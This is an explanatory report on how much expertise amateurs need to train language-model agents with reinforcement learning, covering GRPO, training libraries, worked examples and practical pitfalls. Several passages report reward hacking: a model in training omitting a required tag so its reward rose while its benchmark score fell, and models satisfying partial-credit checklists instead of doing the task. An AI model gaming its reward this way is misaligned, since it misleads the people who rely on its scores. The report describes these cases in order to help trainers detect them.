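# The Expertise Needed for Amateurs to Train AI Agents with Reinforcement Learning

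## How a language model is trained by reinforcement learning to act as an agent

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model on the outcomes of its own multi-step attempts at tasks in which it uses tools. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a second program, called the harness, finds the requests in the model's text, such as a web search or code to run, carries them out and adds the results to the text for the model to continue. Reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, distinguishes this from earlier training, which rewards a single response to a prompt, because an agent takes many actions in an environment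 that it sees only in part and that changes as it acts.

Large companies were the first to use reinforcement learning on language models. According to a developer guide from the chip maker NVIDIA, OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same with its R1 model. Free software now offers the same methods to anyone who can buy or rent a graphics processor (GPU). People disagree about how much skill someone needs to train a better agent with that software.

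### One training cycle

In a small experiment reported in *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) trained a model to do chores in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of a household. The model receives a description of a room and a task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. It acts by writing commands, which are its tools, and the simulator returns text describing what happens.

Amateurs start by downloading a base model whose owner has released the weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Zhai and Wang used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with seven billion weights. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights.

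The environment consists of the tasks, the tools and the scoring code. Its verifier gives each finished attempt a numerical score. For a coding agent, the verifier may run a set of tests. In ALFWorld, it checks whether the household is in the state the task requires. NVIDIA advises beginners to start with the simplest reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else.

The model then attempts each task several times. One complete attempt, with every tool call and reply, is called a rollout. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model computes. Zhai and Wang drew ten tasks per round and ran eight rollouts of each, with at most 30 commands per rollout. Since every command requires a separate call to the model, one task can require about 240 calls. This phase, rather than the training itself, took up some 95% of their running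 time.

After the verifier scores the rollouts, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The updated model then produces the next round of rollouts. In a full run, Zhai and Wang completed 60 rounds, for a total of 4,800 rollouts. Every tenth round, they also ran the model on 50 tasks not used in training. Such a check is a held-out test only if the experimenter has not used those tasks for training or for choosing settings. NVIDIA recommends also running a held-out test before the first update, to provide a baseline for the trained model.

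Supervised fine-tuning, the more familiar way to adapt a model, needs no environment or reward. The trainer collects examples of good behaviour, written by people or generated by a stronger model, and raises the probability of every token in them. The method suits cases where good examples exist, but Zhang and colleagues note that enough high-quality examples are hard to obtain. It also limits the model to imitation. According to *SENTINEL* (2026), the model copies another system's attempts in supervised fine-tuning, whereas in agentic reinforcement learning it learns from its own interactions with the environment, including its mistakes. But because the model produces this training data during the run, the trainer cannot read through it beforehand, and a fault in the verifier or the harness directly affects the next update.

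In practice, people combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. NVIDIA suggests starting with supervised fine-tuning if the model needs it, then using reinforcement learning, testing the model, examining its failures, and repeating the process.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The training software needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on a task, to judge how much a reward should count. Every attempt at an easy task may earn a reward of 1, so the same reward is more informative on a hard task where only one attempt in eight succeeds. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, which takes up memory, to estimate the baseline. DeepSeek's researchers removed the second model in their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward from several rollouts of the same task as the baseline.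 NVIDIA calls GRPO a good default for tasks that code can check, and most software aimed at small teams offers it.

For each rollout the method computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, m is the mean reward of its group, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far they spread around the mean.

If two of eight rollouts of a task succeed, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make every token the model wrote in the two successes more probable, in proportion to 1.73, and every token it wrote in the six failures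 less probable, in proportion to 0.58.

The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

| Successes in eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The formula reinforces rare successes strongly and routine ones weakly, as it should, but it has known flaws, and the software leaves some choices to the user. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual of a widely used free library, warns that dividing by the standard deviation can bias training by task difficulty. When nearly all rollouts of a task fail or nearly all succeed, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates that task's weight. Users can turn the division off, but the size of the updates then depends directly on the scale of the rewards. The original method also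 penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. The library omits this penalty by default because several studies found it inessential. A novice can accept the defaults without ever learning that these choices exist, and whether that is safe depends on the task.

### Why the starting model must already succeed sometimes

The top and bottom rows of the table matter most to anyone choosing a model. When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. This is a bigger problem when all eight fail, because the trainer wants the model to master those tasks, whereas a model that succeeds every time has little left to learn.

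The success rate determines how often a group carries no signal. If the model solves a task in 2% of attempts, the chance that eight independent rollouts all fail is 0.98 to the eighth power, or about 85%. Only about one group in seven then carries a signal, and at 240 model calls per group, each useful group takes roughly 1,600 calls. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 125 is useful. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) calculates that more than half of groups of eight carry no signal when the success rate is below about 8.3%. It also gives the expected variance of rewards within a group as p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is the success rate and g is the number of rollouts. The variance is greatest at a success rate of 50% and about thirteen times smaller at 2%.

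Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Guide*, written for beginners by a maker of free training software, is more optimistic. It says that as long as the chance of a right answer is not zero, the rest is "just a waiting game". That is true in the limit of unlimited attempts, and it may even be good advice for short arithmetic questions, where an attempt takes seconds. But an agent's rollouts can take minutes each, and someone paying for GPU time by the hour will run out of money long before reaching that limit.

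An average success rate can also mislead, because GRPO depends on the success rate on each task. A model that solves half of its tasks on average may always solve one half and never the other, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Zhai and Wang collected 100 groups of eight attempts before training: 25 failed throughout, 14 succeeded throughout and 61 were mixed. No single success rate could produce those numbers, since a rate of 16% on every task would give the 25 failed groups but would produce a group of eight successes less than once in a million. The tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty for this model. Before training, Aphale and Liu had a model attempt each candidate problem 16 times and kept the problems that it solved at least once and at most 14 times.

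Groups without signal waste time and also shrink the update. The software averages the update over all rollouts in a batch, including those with zero advantage. Zhai and Wang point out that if half the rollouts have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every rollout fails and the relative performance of the model, across several points in training. This may not mean that such groups hold the model back, since a weaker model fails on more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

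Researchers have devised several ways to reduce this waste. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists two of the better-known methods. DAPO detects such groups and replaces them with fresh ones, while GRESO predicts which tasks will be uninformative and skips them. Zhai and Wang stop a group at the tenth command if its eight rollouts have been nearly identical so far, which made their runs 10.7% faster. All three methods save computing time, but none of them enables a model to succeed at a task it could not already do.

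For that, the trainer has to change the starting conditions: pick a stronger base model, write easier tasks, or use supervised fine-tuning to show the model what a solution looks like. Too much fine-tuning can hurt later reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a coding model of three billion weights on 5,000 problems with worked solutions, for between one and nearly six passes through the data. More passes raised its success rate on single attempts from 15.1% to 18.7%. They then trained each version with the same 400 steps of GRPO, and the order reversed. The version with one pass peaked at an 81% chance of solving a test problem at least once in ten tries, while the version with the most passes, which had the highest starting score, peaked at 48%. They attribute this to long imitation narrowing the range of the model's answers, so that the eight attempts in a group come out nearly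 alike and the group has no spread. A larger model from another family, which solved 35 to 41% of problems at the outset, showed no such reversal. The study covered only single-answer coding without tools, with two models and 40 test problems during training, so the result may not hold generally. But the usual rule of thumb, to start from the version that scores highest, failed on the smaller model with all three random seeds.

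According to NVIDIA, reinforcement learning works best when the model can sometimes do the right thing but does not do it reliably, which fits these results. An amateur who knows where to look can see when this condition fails. From the first step of a run, Hugging Face's library logs the share of rollouts that belong to groups in which every rollout received the same reward.

### What many turns add

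Much of the published work on GRPO uses single questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. In each attempt, the model writes one response and the verifier compares it with the known solution. Training an agent uses the same formula, but an agent's rollouts differ in ways that make training harder.

A rollout interleaves the model's own words with search results, error messages and file contents, and the update must apply only to the model's words. If the software made every token of a successful rollout more probable, it would also train the model to make up search results. *Agentic RL*, Wolfe's overview of recent research, describes the standard remedy, which is called a mask. This is a list with a one for every token the model wrote and a zero for every other token, and the software multiplies the training signal by it. Search-R1, a project that trains models to answer questions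 with a search engine, masks retrieved text in this way to keep training stable, according to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025). Free libraries now do much of this bookkeeping. Hugging Face's library also needs the formatting of earlier messages to stay the same when a tool reply arrives, and it corrects the formatting automatically for the model families it recognizes. With other models, the user may have to notice the problem.

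An agent's tools can also change its environment, for example by editing a file or deleting a row in a database. If eight rollouts of one task shared a copy of the environment, they could interfere with one another. Each rollout therefore needs its own fresh copy, and a large training run may need thousands of copies at a time.

Every tool reply makes the text longer, and the model has to process all of it to choose its next action. Harnesses limit the length by cutting replies short or summarising earlier steps. Summarising causes problems for GRPO, because it breaks one long rollout into several pieces, and two rollouts of the same task may break into different numbers of pieces. According to Wolfe, the developers of GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, gave up GRPO for this reason and went back to PPO, which uses a second model. Most amateur projects involve much shorter tasks, and GRPO remains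 the most common choice.

The hardest difference is that a single reward applies to dozens of decisions. Suppose a rollout in the household succeeds after 30 commands, ten of which pointlessly opened and closed drawers. All 30 receive the same +1.73. In a failed rollout, one bad command may have spoiled 29 sensible ones, and all 30 receive −0.58. Over many rollouts this evens out, because useful commands appear more often in successes than in failures. The longer the task, the more rollouts it takes to separate the decisions that mattered from those that didn't.

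One answer is to reward progress along the way. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, a coding agent earns 0.1 for selecting the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing part of the tests and 1 for finishing the job. The guide warns that too much of this can train the model to satisfy the checklist instead of doing the task. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the environment's builder intended. Extra signals also don't always help. In an experiment called ToRL, which Wolfe describes, researchers penalized a model for writing code that would not run. The penalty worked no better than rewarding the final answer alone, and the researchers suspect that it made the model too cautious. AgentGym-RL, another project in Wolfe's overview, instead shortened the chain of decisions by limiting the model to 8 turns per task at first,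 then 12, then 15.

### Amateurs, novices and three levels of success

Here, an amateur is a person or small group working outside a large AI laboratory and without a dedicated training team. The word refers to resources, not talent, so a professional software engineer who trains models at the weekend and a three-person start-up are both amateurs. A novice is an amateur who has never trained a model before. Zhai and Wang, two researchers at Fudan University who used workstation GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory, count as amateurs by their resources, but they are hardly novices, since they devised and tested a change to the training method. Evidence of what such people can do should not be presented as evidence about novices.

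Someone who claims to have trained an agent over a weekend and someone who claims that training agents takes a team of specialists may both be right if they have different achievements in mind. This report therefore distinguishes three levels of success.

Reproduction means repeating a published recipe and getting roughly the published result. Unsloth's *Train your own reasoning model with GRPO*, for example, explains step by step how to train on GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems, and supplies the code that loads the data. Unsloth tells readers to expect at least 300 training steps before the reward rises, and perhaps 12 hours for decent results. A course by Hugging Face contains a similar exercise with the reward functions already written. The shortest script in the manual for Hugging Face's library is about ten lines long and trains a very small model in about a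 day on eight GPUs. None of these recipes involves tools, so they teach the method without the complications of many turns. The library's manual does include a script for agents, and a toy environment whose only tool adds a number to a counter.

An own-task agent is a model that its builder has improved on a task of their own, with a held-out test to confirm the gain. Suppose the owner of a web shop wants a model to look up orders and issue refunds in her own system. She trains it on several hundred past requests and tests it on another hundred. It handles 70 correctly, up from 50 before training. Nobody has written the environment for her, so she has to build a safe copy of the shop's database, write code that recognises a correct refund, and find requests that the base model gets right some of the time. NVIDIA suggests running the reward function on 50 to 100 of the model's outputs before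 training and comparing the scores with one's own judgement, which takes patience and knowledge of the shop more than mathematics. Zhai and Wang's experiment resembles this level in its size and in its test on unseen tasks, but they used a public environment and did not have to build one.

A general agent is a model that has become better at long and varied work, as shown by its results on several outside benchmarks. NVIDIA, for example, trained Nemotron 3 Super with 37 datasets and 21 verifiers, each a piece of software that someone had to write and check. The company generated about 1.2 million rollouts, roughly 250 times as many as in a full run of Zhai and Wang's.

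## The case that ordinary developers can now train agents

In June 2026 the newsletter Turing Post listed ten free programs for agentic reinforcement learning and called them tools "that anyone can use to build, train, and optimize their own agents". People who write such software made a more specific claim in *From Responses To Trajectories*, a talk at the 2026 European PyTorch conference. They said that the hard part of training an agent is running the rollouts, which involves environments, tools, masking, batching and rewards, and that TRL, Hugging Face's free training library, "provides that orchestration layer".

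The argument has four steps:

1. Experts have written the difficult software once, and anyone can download it.
2. The default settings and worked examples contain the experts' choices, so users don't have to make those choices.
3. Users only have to describe a task and write code that scores it.
4. Many people can do that.

A stronger version of the argument is that developers can also pay a training service to do what they still lack the skill to do, or delegate the work to an AI coding assistant.

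Several of the people who argue this have a commercial interest in it. Prime Intellect, which develops the libraries verifiers and prime-rl, rents out GPUs. The project page of ART, a library by the company OpenPipe, opens with an advertisement for a paid training service from Weights & Biases. rLLM comes from a university laboratory at Berkeley, but its sponsors include Fireworks AI and Modal, whose services the library offers as options. A company that rents out GPUs earns as much from a failed run as from a successful one, so its optimism about beginners needs independent evidence.

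### The parts that users no longer write

*Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025), a comparison written for the computing company Anyscale, divides a training library into a generator, which produces and scores the rollouts, and a trainer, which updates the weights. Multi-step agents are the hardest to support because their rollouts differ greatly in length. Without a library, a developer would have to write both the generator and the trainer before the first update.

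TRL now natively supports multi-step training in arbitrary environments, which it did not when Griggs and Moritz revised their comparison in September 2025. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the user supplies the environment as an ordinary Python class whose functions become the model's tools. TRL copies the environment for each rollout and serves as the harness. Unsloth, which builds on TRL, adds custom GPU code that reduces the memory needed for training.

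OpenPipe wrote ART (Agent Reinforcement Trainer) for developers who already have a program in which a model takes several steps. The program can run on a laptop while the model runs on a server with a GPU. After the developer's code assigns a reward to each rollout, the server stops answering requests, trains a LoRA adapter with GRPO, loads the new adapter and resumes.

Brown's *Verifiers* (2025), which Prime Intellect now develops, automates more of the work on the environment. In Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, a rewrite released in July 2026, an environment consists of a taskset (the tasks, tools and scoring code), a harness and a runtime (the isolated space where a rollout takes place). The library now starts, repairs and cleans up these spaces, which environment builders used to do themselves, and its companion prime-rl does the training.

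Some libraries can train an existing agent without changes to its code. In rLLM, a relay between the agent and the model records the tokens and probabilities needed for training. Users of AReaL, a library from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, connect an agent by replacing the web address and access key it uses to reach its model. TRL has an experimental version of the same idea. Hugging Face's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* demonstrates it on a coding agent that keeps its own tools and planner.

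Other libraries are mainly for large runs. ByteDance's verl, OpenRLHF and Berkeley's SkyRL can use a program called Ray to spread the work over many GPUs. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) rates the infrastructure burden as very high for verl, high for OpenRLHF and low for TRL. TRL is Hugging Face's own library, and the company acknowledges that parts of the comparison are qualitative judgments.

The table below combines the makers' descriptions with the comparisons by Hugging Face, Griggs and Moritz, and Turing Post. The date for AReaL 2.0 comes from a third-party listing, DEV.co's *AReaL*. Stars are bookmarks by users of GitHub, which hosts most of this code.

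| Framework | Intended user | Smallest hardware | Multi-turn support | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Users of Hugging Face's models and data | One GPU | Yes, new since 2025 | Version 1.0 in March, 1.12 by September |
| Unsloth | People training on their own computer | One consumer GPU | Tool calling | Desktop interface for training and running models |
| ART | Developers with a working Python agent | One GPU, local or rented | Yes | 10,600 stars in August |
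| verifiers with prime-rl | Builders of environments | One NVIDIA GPU, tested from the RTX 3090 up | Yes | verifiers 0.4.1 in November, still marked beta |
| rLLM | Teams with an agent in any harness | One machine, with a hosted service doing the training | Yes | More than 60 built-in benchmarks |
| AReaL | Researchers and developers who need speed | One machine | Yes | Version 2.0 in July |
| SkyRL | Researchers working on long tasks | Designed for clusters | Yes | Covers training, environments and evaluation |
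| verl | Teams training very large models | Designed for clusters | Yes | 20,200 stars in March |
| OpenRLHF | Teams training large models | Designed for clusters | Yes | 9,200 stars in March |

The claim that experts have written the difficult parts and shared them is therefore well supported, and four of the nine entries run on a single GPU. It is less certain that the parts work together without repairs. According to Hugging Face, probably "no post-training library is really stable yet", because researchers keep changing the methods.

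### Defaults, worked examples and courses

ART's developers say that its default settings "have been optimized for training efficiency and stability", and their quick start doesn't require the user to choose any. According to OpenPipe, a beginner opens a free account with Weights & Biases, pastes the access key into a notebook (a web page with code that runs in place) and presses "Run all". The model then starts learning to play the number puzzle 2048. The project page lists eleven such notebooks, including ones on searching email, playing the word game Codenames and using a weather service.

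Prime Intellect's *PRIME-RL* offers five worked examples and gives hardware and times for some of them. A model with 0.6 billion weights learns to reverse short texts on one consumer GPU in a few minutes. A model with four billion learns to sort names over several turns in just over an hour on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. A third example uses mathematics problems that the starting model already solves 20 to 80% of the time. Selecting such problems keeps most groups informative and is an important piece of expertise. The selection is already made for anyone who runs the example, but people who bring a new task have to make it themselves.

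Default settings don't suit every task. In TRL, the maximum length applies to a whole rollout, including the tool replies, and Hugging Face tells users to raise it for long tasks because the default is usually between 256 and 1,024 tokens. A beginner who doesn't know this may see the model stop in the middle of a game and blame the model. In March 2026, Hugging Face announced plans for automatic warnings that "a beginner can act on immediately", such as a message that the rewards within a group hardly differ and that the user should revise the reward function. It said it was planning these because "training is still too often driven by vibes", with people seeing a few better samples and convincing themselves that the run is working.

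Written lessons are also plentiful. Weights & Biases published ART tutorials in September and October 2025. By July 2026, Daily Dose of Data Science had an online course whose twelfth chapter moves from single answers to agents. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation links to the company's "smol course" on training released models, and by August 2026 the company also had three tutorials on different ways to connect an agent to the trainer.

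These materials age quickly. Hugging Face's *TRL* package page lists twelve feature releases after version 1.0, all within about half a year. Prime Intellect's *Overview* of the verifiers documentation calls the older kind of environment deprecated and says a future release will remove it. An amateur who follows a verifiers tutorial from 2025 may therefore be learning an interface that is due to be removed. A novice may not realise, as an experienced engineer would, that the resulting error messages come from a version problem.

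### One example from installation to the first update

Prime Intellect's introduction to the new verifiers includes a small, complete taskset on addition. The taskset uses no tools, but it shows how the work divides between the user and the software.

The user installs prime-rl with one command and Prime Intellect's command-line tool with another. The taskset itself takes seventeen lines of Python, apart from comments and blank lines. In full, the user writes:

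- a data type with one field, which holds the correct answer as a whole number;
- a scoring function, which returns 1 if the model's last reply is exactly that number and 0 otherwise;
- a loading function, which creates a hundred questions of the form "What is 7 + 7?";
- one import line at the top and one line at the end that lets the library find the taskset;
- a settings file for the training run.

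A sample settings file that Prime Intellect published in May 2026 has nine values, including the model's name, 100 training steps, a batch size of 256, eight rollouts per task and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

The software does everything else, so the user writes no training code. The harness sends a question to the model, and a relay records the exact tokens of the reply with their probabilities. The scoring function then runs on the recorded rollout. After collecting a batch, prime-rl makes its first update to the model.

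But the short scoring function compares the whole reply with the correct number, so a model that writes "7 + 7 = 14" scores 0. Since current models can already add small numbers, training on these tasks would mostly teach the model to reply with only the number. If all eight replies to a question are full sentences, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. The example also has no held-out test questions. These problems don't matter in a demonstration, but a user who adapted the code to a real task would need to notice them all.

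An environment with a tool takes somewhat more code. Hugging Face's example trains a model to play Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. It consists of a class with one tool, a one-line reward function, a prompt repeated a thousand times and a handful of settings. Writing it required knowing that the game server returns the entire history after every guess, and adding code to pass on only the new part. The example runs on one GPU. A model with 1.7 billion weights learned to repeat itself less and guess better, but did not win consistently. A larger model from OpenAI did, but needed much more computing power. Prime Intellect's Wordle example uses a model of the same size as the first, but starts with supervised fine-tuning and takes a few hours on two to four H100s.

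### Describing a task and its score

Optimists mainly argue that users need to supply only what they know best. According to rLLM's instructions, users supply two functions, one that runs the agent and one that scores the result. Developers who already have an agent already have the first function. Weights & Biases' *Tutorial The OpenPipe ART project* promotes ART mainly on the grounds that developers can keep running their agent as it is, whereas older libraries force them to rebuild their program around the trainer.

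The developer still has to define the reward, and Hugging Face gives advice on this that a careful programmer can follow. In its experiments with Wordle and Sudoku, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gave a cleaner signal than partial credit. It recommends scoring the final state rather than the steps taken to reach it, and playing a few rounds by hand before training. If a capable model cannot score higher than random play, the reward probably needs work.

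Code cannot check the results of some tasks, such as writing a helpful reply to a customer. For these, OpenPipe offers RULER, which uses another language model to compare and score the rollouts in a group. An earlier project page for ART contrasts "hours of reward engineering" with a single line that calls RULER, and reports that RULER matched or beat handwritten rewards on three of four benchmarks. This result comes from RULER's maker and covers very few tasks. RULER also shifts the difficulty from writing a reward to finding out whether the judging model's preferences match the user's.

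The sellers themselves limit which tasks they recommend for training. Weights & Biases' *Getting started with the Agent Reinforcement Trainer ART* recommends tasks that open models can already solve at least 30% of the time and whose success the user can verify clearly and consistently. The 30% figure is sensible because, at that rate, all eight rollouts of a task fail only about 6% of the time. But the recommendation excludes tasks that current open models fail at, including many for which people most want a better agent.

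Users can also take an environment that someone else has built. Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* hosts tasksets made by its users, which others can install with one command. Hugging Face hosts a similar collection in a format called OpenEnv, including games, web browsing and a driving simulator. It advises users to copy an environment to their own account before training, because a shared one may not handle many simultaneous connections. A third format, Harbor, packages each task with its instructions, an isolated computer and a verifier. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to use these tasks in TRL, and Prime Intellect shows how to load Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, into the verifiers library in a few lines of code.

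Shared environments make it much easier to reproduce existing work, but they help less when developers want to train an agent for their own task. The owner of a web shop, for example, is unlikely to find a copy of her order system in a public collection. She can borrow the structure of someone else's taskset, but she still has to decide what counts as a correct refund.

### How many people could do it

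The best reason to think many people could write such a score is that programmers already do something similar. An automated test sets up a situation, runs a piece of code and checks the outcome, and a verifier does the same with a rollout. Anyone who can write good tests for their own software has most of the programming skill that the addition and Wordle examples require. One important difference is that ordinary code doesn't change in response to its tests, whereas a model in training may learn reward hacking.

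Usage figures show wide interest. In March 2026, Hugging Face reported three million monthly downloads of TRL, compared with about 100,000 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. Verl's GitHub stars rose from 12,900 in September 2025 to 20,200 in March 2026. But TRL covers more than 75 training methods, many of which involve no reinforcement learning, and automated systems download packages repeatedly. Hugging Face cites "thousands of users between them" for Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular programs built on TRL, which may be closer to the number of people involved. It also acknowledges that most uses of TRL are private and hard to count. These figures don't measure how many people trained an agent or confirmed an improvement on a held-out test.

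The case is strong for reproducing existing results, because someone with basic programming skills can start a published recipe, sometimes without writing any code. It is weaker for training an agent on one's own task. That depends on how well people who have never trained a model can write and check the scoring, and the software's makers have offered demonstrations but not a count of how many users succeeded. The case is weakest for a general agent. With the same kind of settings file an amateur would use, Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large Chinese model, to write better software. But the training took two days on six servers with H200 GPUs, and the company's own staff had built the training system.

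### Renting or delegating what is left

The stronger version of the argument is that some skill is still necessary, but users can buy it. ART's project page advertises a service that manages the GPUs so that customers can concentrate on their data, environment and reward function. rLLM can pass the training to Tinker, a hosted service, and AReaL's developers show how to connect an existing agent to their own training service.

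Coding assistants could take over part of the remaining work. The verifiers package already includes separate instructions for them, which are more detailed than its short guides for people. Hugging Face plans to design its warnings so that an assistant can read them and adjust the run. If both succeed, an amateur could describe the web shop's refunds in plain English, let an assistant write the environment and let a service train the model. The amateur would still need to know the shop well enough to recognize when the model had earned the full reward for a wrong refund.

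## The case that training agents still takes specialists

Weights & Biases, which sells hosted training with ART, warns on its product page, *Agent Reinforcement Trainer (ART)*, that in reinforcement learning "small, nuanced mistakes can prevent convergence or cause instability". A run that does not converge never settles at a good level of performance. The company promises that the library hides this difficulty from users, but many people who train agents for a living doubt that software can hide all of it.

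Some of their doubt concerns the software. Wang (2026), in *Opportunities in the Open-Source Agentic RL Landscape*, reviewed eight training projects and found no widely adopted open pipeline that covers the whole job. He calls verl, the best known, hard to use in practice, and notes that another project, Slime, comes without data or recipes. But his definition of the whole job includes a stage that few amateurs need, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a stronger model's corrections. He also leaves out TRL, Unsloth and ART, the libraries that most clearly target small teams. His findings therefore apply more to someone building a general agent than to the owner of a web shop.

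The stronger argument is about the decisions that remain after the software works.

### Five skills

An amateur has to choose a task and a base model that sometimes succeeds at it, write an environment and a verifier, run rollouts at scale, read the training curves, diagnose failures, and test the result honestly. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, have described their own mistakes in most of these areas. HKU SPACE AI Hub, a Hong Kong education site, carries copies of two of their guides, *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* and *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026).

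Choosing a task starts with measuring how often the base model succeeds at it. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments for AI laboratories. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. That is far below the 30% that Weights & Biases recommends to ART users, probably because a laboratory can run many more rollouts per task. A score of zero is harder to interpret, because the task may be too hard or impossible as written, or the model may be answering in a format the verifier cannot read.

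Nobody can learn from a guide how broad the task should be. The AWS engineers first trained a model on all of SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures from 12 fields. The tasks competed with one another and the reward fluctuated, so the engineers narrowed the training to aircraft inspection. Yet *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) found that training on several kinds of task improved results. The web-shop owner could cite one result for training on refunds alone and the other for adding exchanges and address changes. She also may not know yet what customers will ask for. According to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026), teams discover the range of requests only as people use the agent.

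Writing the environment means building a safe imitation of the systems the agent will work in, because an agent learning by trial and error in the real shop would issue real refunds. In the SageMaker guide on HKU SPACE AI Hub, the engineers recommend replaying recorded replies for tools that only look things up. For tools that change something, the environment has to delete whatever a rollout created, even if the rollout crashes. The verifier also has to withstand cheating, and one founder told Barber and Denain that checking for this takes "many many iterations".

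A harder decision is whether to reward a good habit when the final result is wrong. In the Nova Forge guide on HKU SPACE AI Hub, AWS engineers describe training a small model to ask a clarifying question before writing code. At first they gave it a bonus for asking only if the finished code passed its tests. The model almost never received the bonus because its code almost always failed. Another part of the reward favoured short conversations, so the model learned to guess immediately. All the rollouts in a group came out alike, and learning stopped. The engineers then gave the bonus whether or not the code was correct, as long as the model eventually wrote some. The original rule might have worked on easier tasks.

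However, this skill may not require a machine-learning specialist. Another founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the subject and skill at prompting matter more than knowledge of machine learning when creating tasks, which favours the shop owner.

The third skill is running enough rollouts in a reasonable time. The default settings in AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* are 128 tasks with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts per update, with at most 96 running at once. If each rollout takes two minutes, one update's rollouts take about 21 minutes, and 50 updates' rollouts take about 18 hours. The builder also has to decide how many turns to allow in each rollout. The AWS engineers' rule of thumb is one and a half times the number a person would need. Wang and Ammanabrolu tried several limits in TextWorld, a text adventure, on tasks with a four-step solution. With a limit of six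 steps, as the rule would suggest, the trained model succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 73% with eight steps and 88% with sixteen. They describe the gains beyond eight steps as marginal, but 15 percentage points might matter to a business using the agent. On real programming tasks, increasing the limit from 10 tool calls to 40 and allowing more text raised the score from 3% to 22%.

A failed run is hard to diagnose because one symptom can have many causes. A flat reward may mean that the updates are too small, that the groups carry no signal, or that a length limit is cutting off the model's replies. The same setting may also need opposite corrections in different runs. AWS advises users to lower the cap on the gradient, the raw signal behind each update, if the model collapses after large spikes, and to raise it cautiously if the gradient stays at the cap while the reward is flat.

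The amateur also has to decide whether to abandon a flat run. AWS considers 50 steps enough to see whether the curve is moving, whereas Unsloth tells beginners to expect at least 300. The numbers aren't comparable, because the two companies have different tasks and batch sizes in mind, and an amateur can't use either to decide when to stop on a new task. A run that looks good at step 50 can still collapse, which AWS says tends to happen between steps 40 and 80 with CISPO, one of the update rules it offers.

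Reliable testing requires a measure of success that is independent of the reward. The guide on HKU SPACE AI Hub describes one SOP-Bench run in which the verifier accepted a looser answer format than the benchmark did. The model learned to leave out a tag that the benchmark required, so the reward rose while the benchmark score fell. AWS's evaluation tool would have missed this because it scores rollouts with the customer's reward function.

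Sometimes the test itself is flawed, and someone has to decide how to fix it. In the aircraft-inspection task, the worked example in the instructions lacked a field that the correct answers contained. The engineers corrected the example, dropped the unanswerable field, and later reported a 13 percent increase in the success rate. The repair was reasonable, but when every field must match, removing one also makes the test easier. The increase can therefore be credited to training only if the base model was also scored on the amended test.

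### Know-how that written instructions do not carry

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but cannot fully write down, such as the feel of dough that needs more flour. Apprentice bakers pick this up quickly because a bad loaf is obvious the same day. People training agents with reinforcement learning don't get such quick feedback, which is the main reason experienced people think it involves so much tacit knowledge.

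In the AWS engineers' coding experiment, for example, the share of rollouts with a clarifying question rose from 34 to 96 percent after the engineers fixed the bonus, and the usual curves looked healthy. But the model barely improved at writing correct code. The part of the verifier meant to test the code, which carried the most weight in the reward, gave every rollout the same score because it never ran the code.

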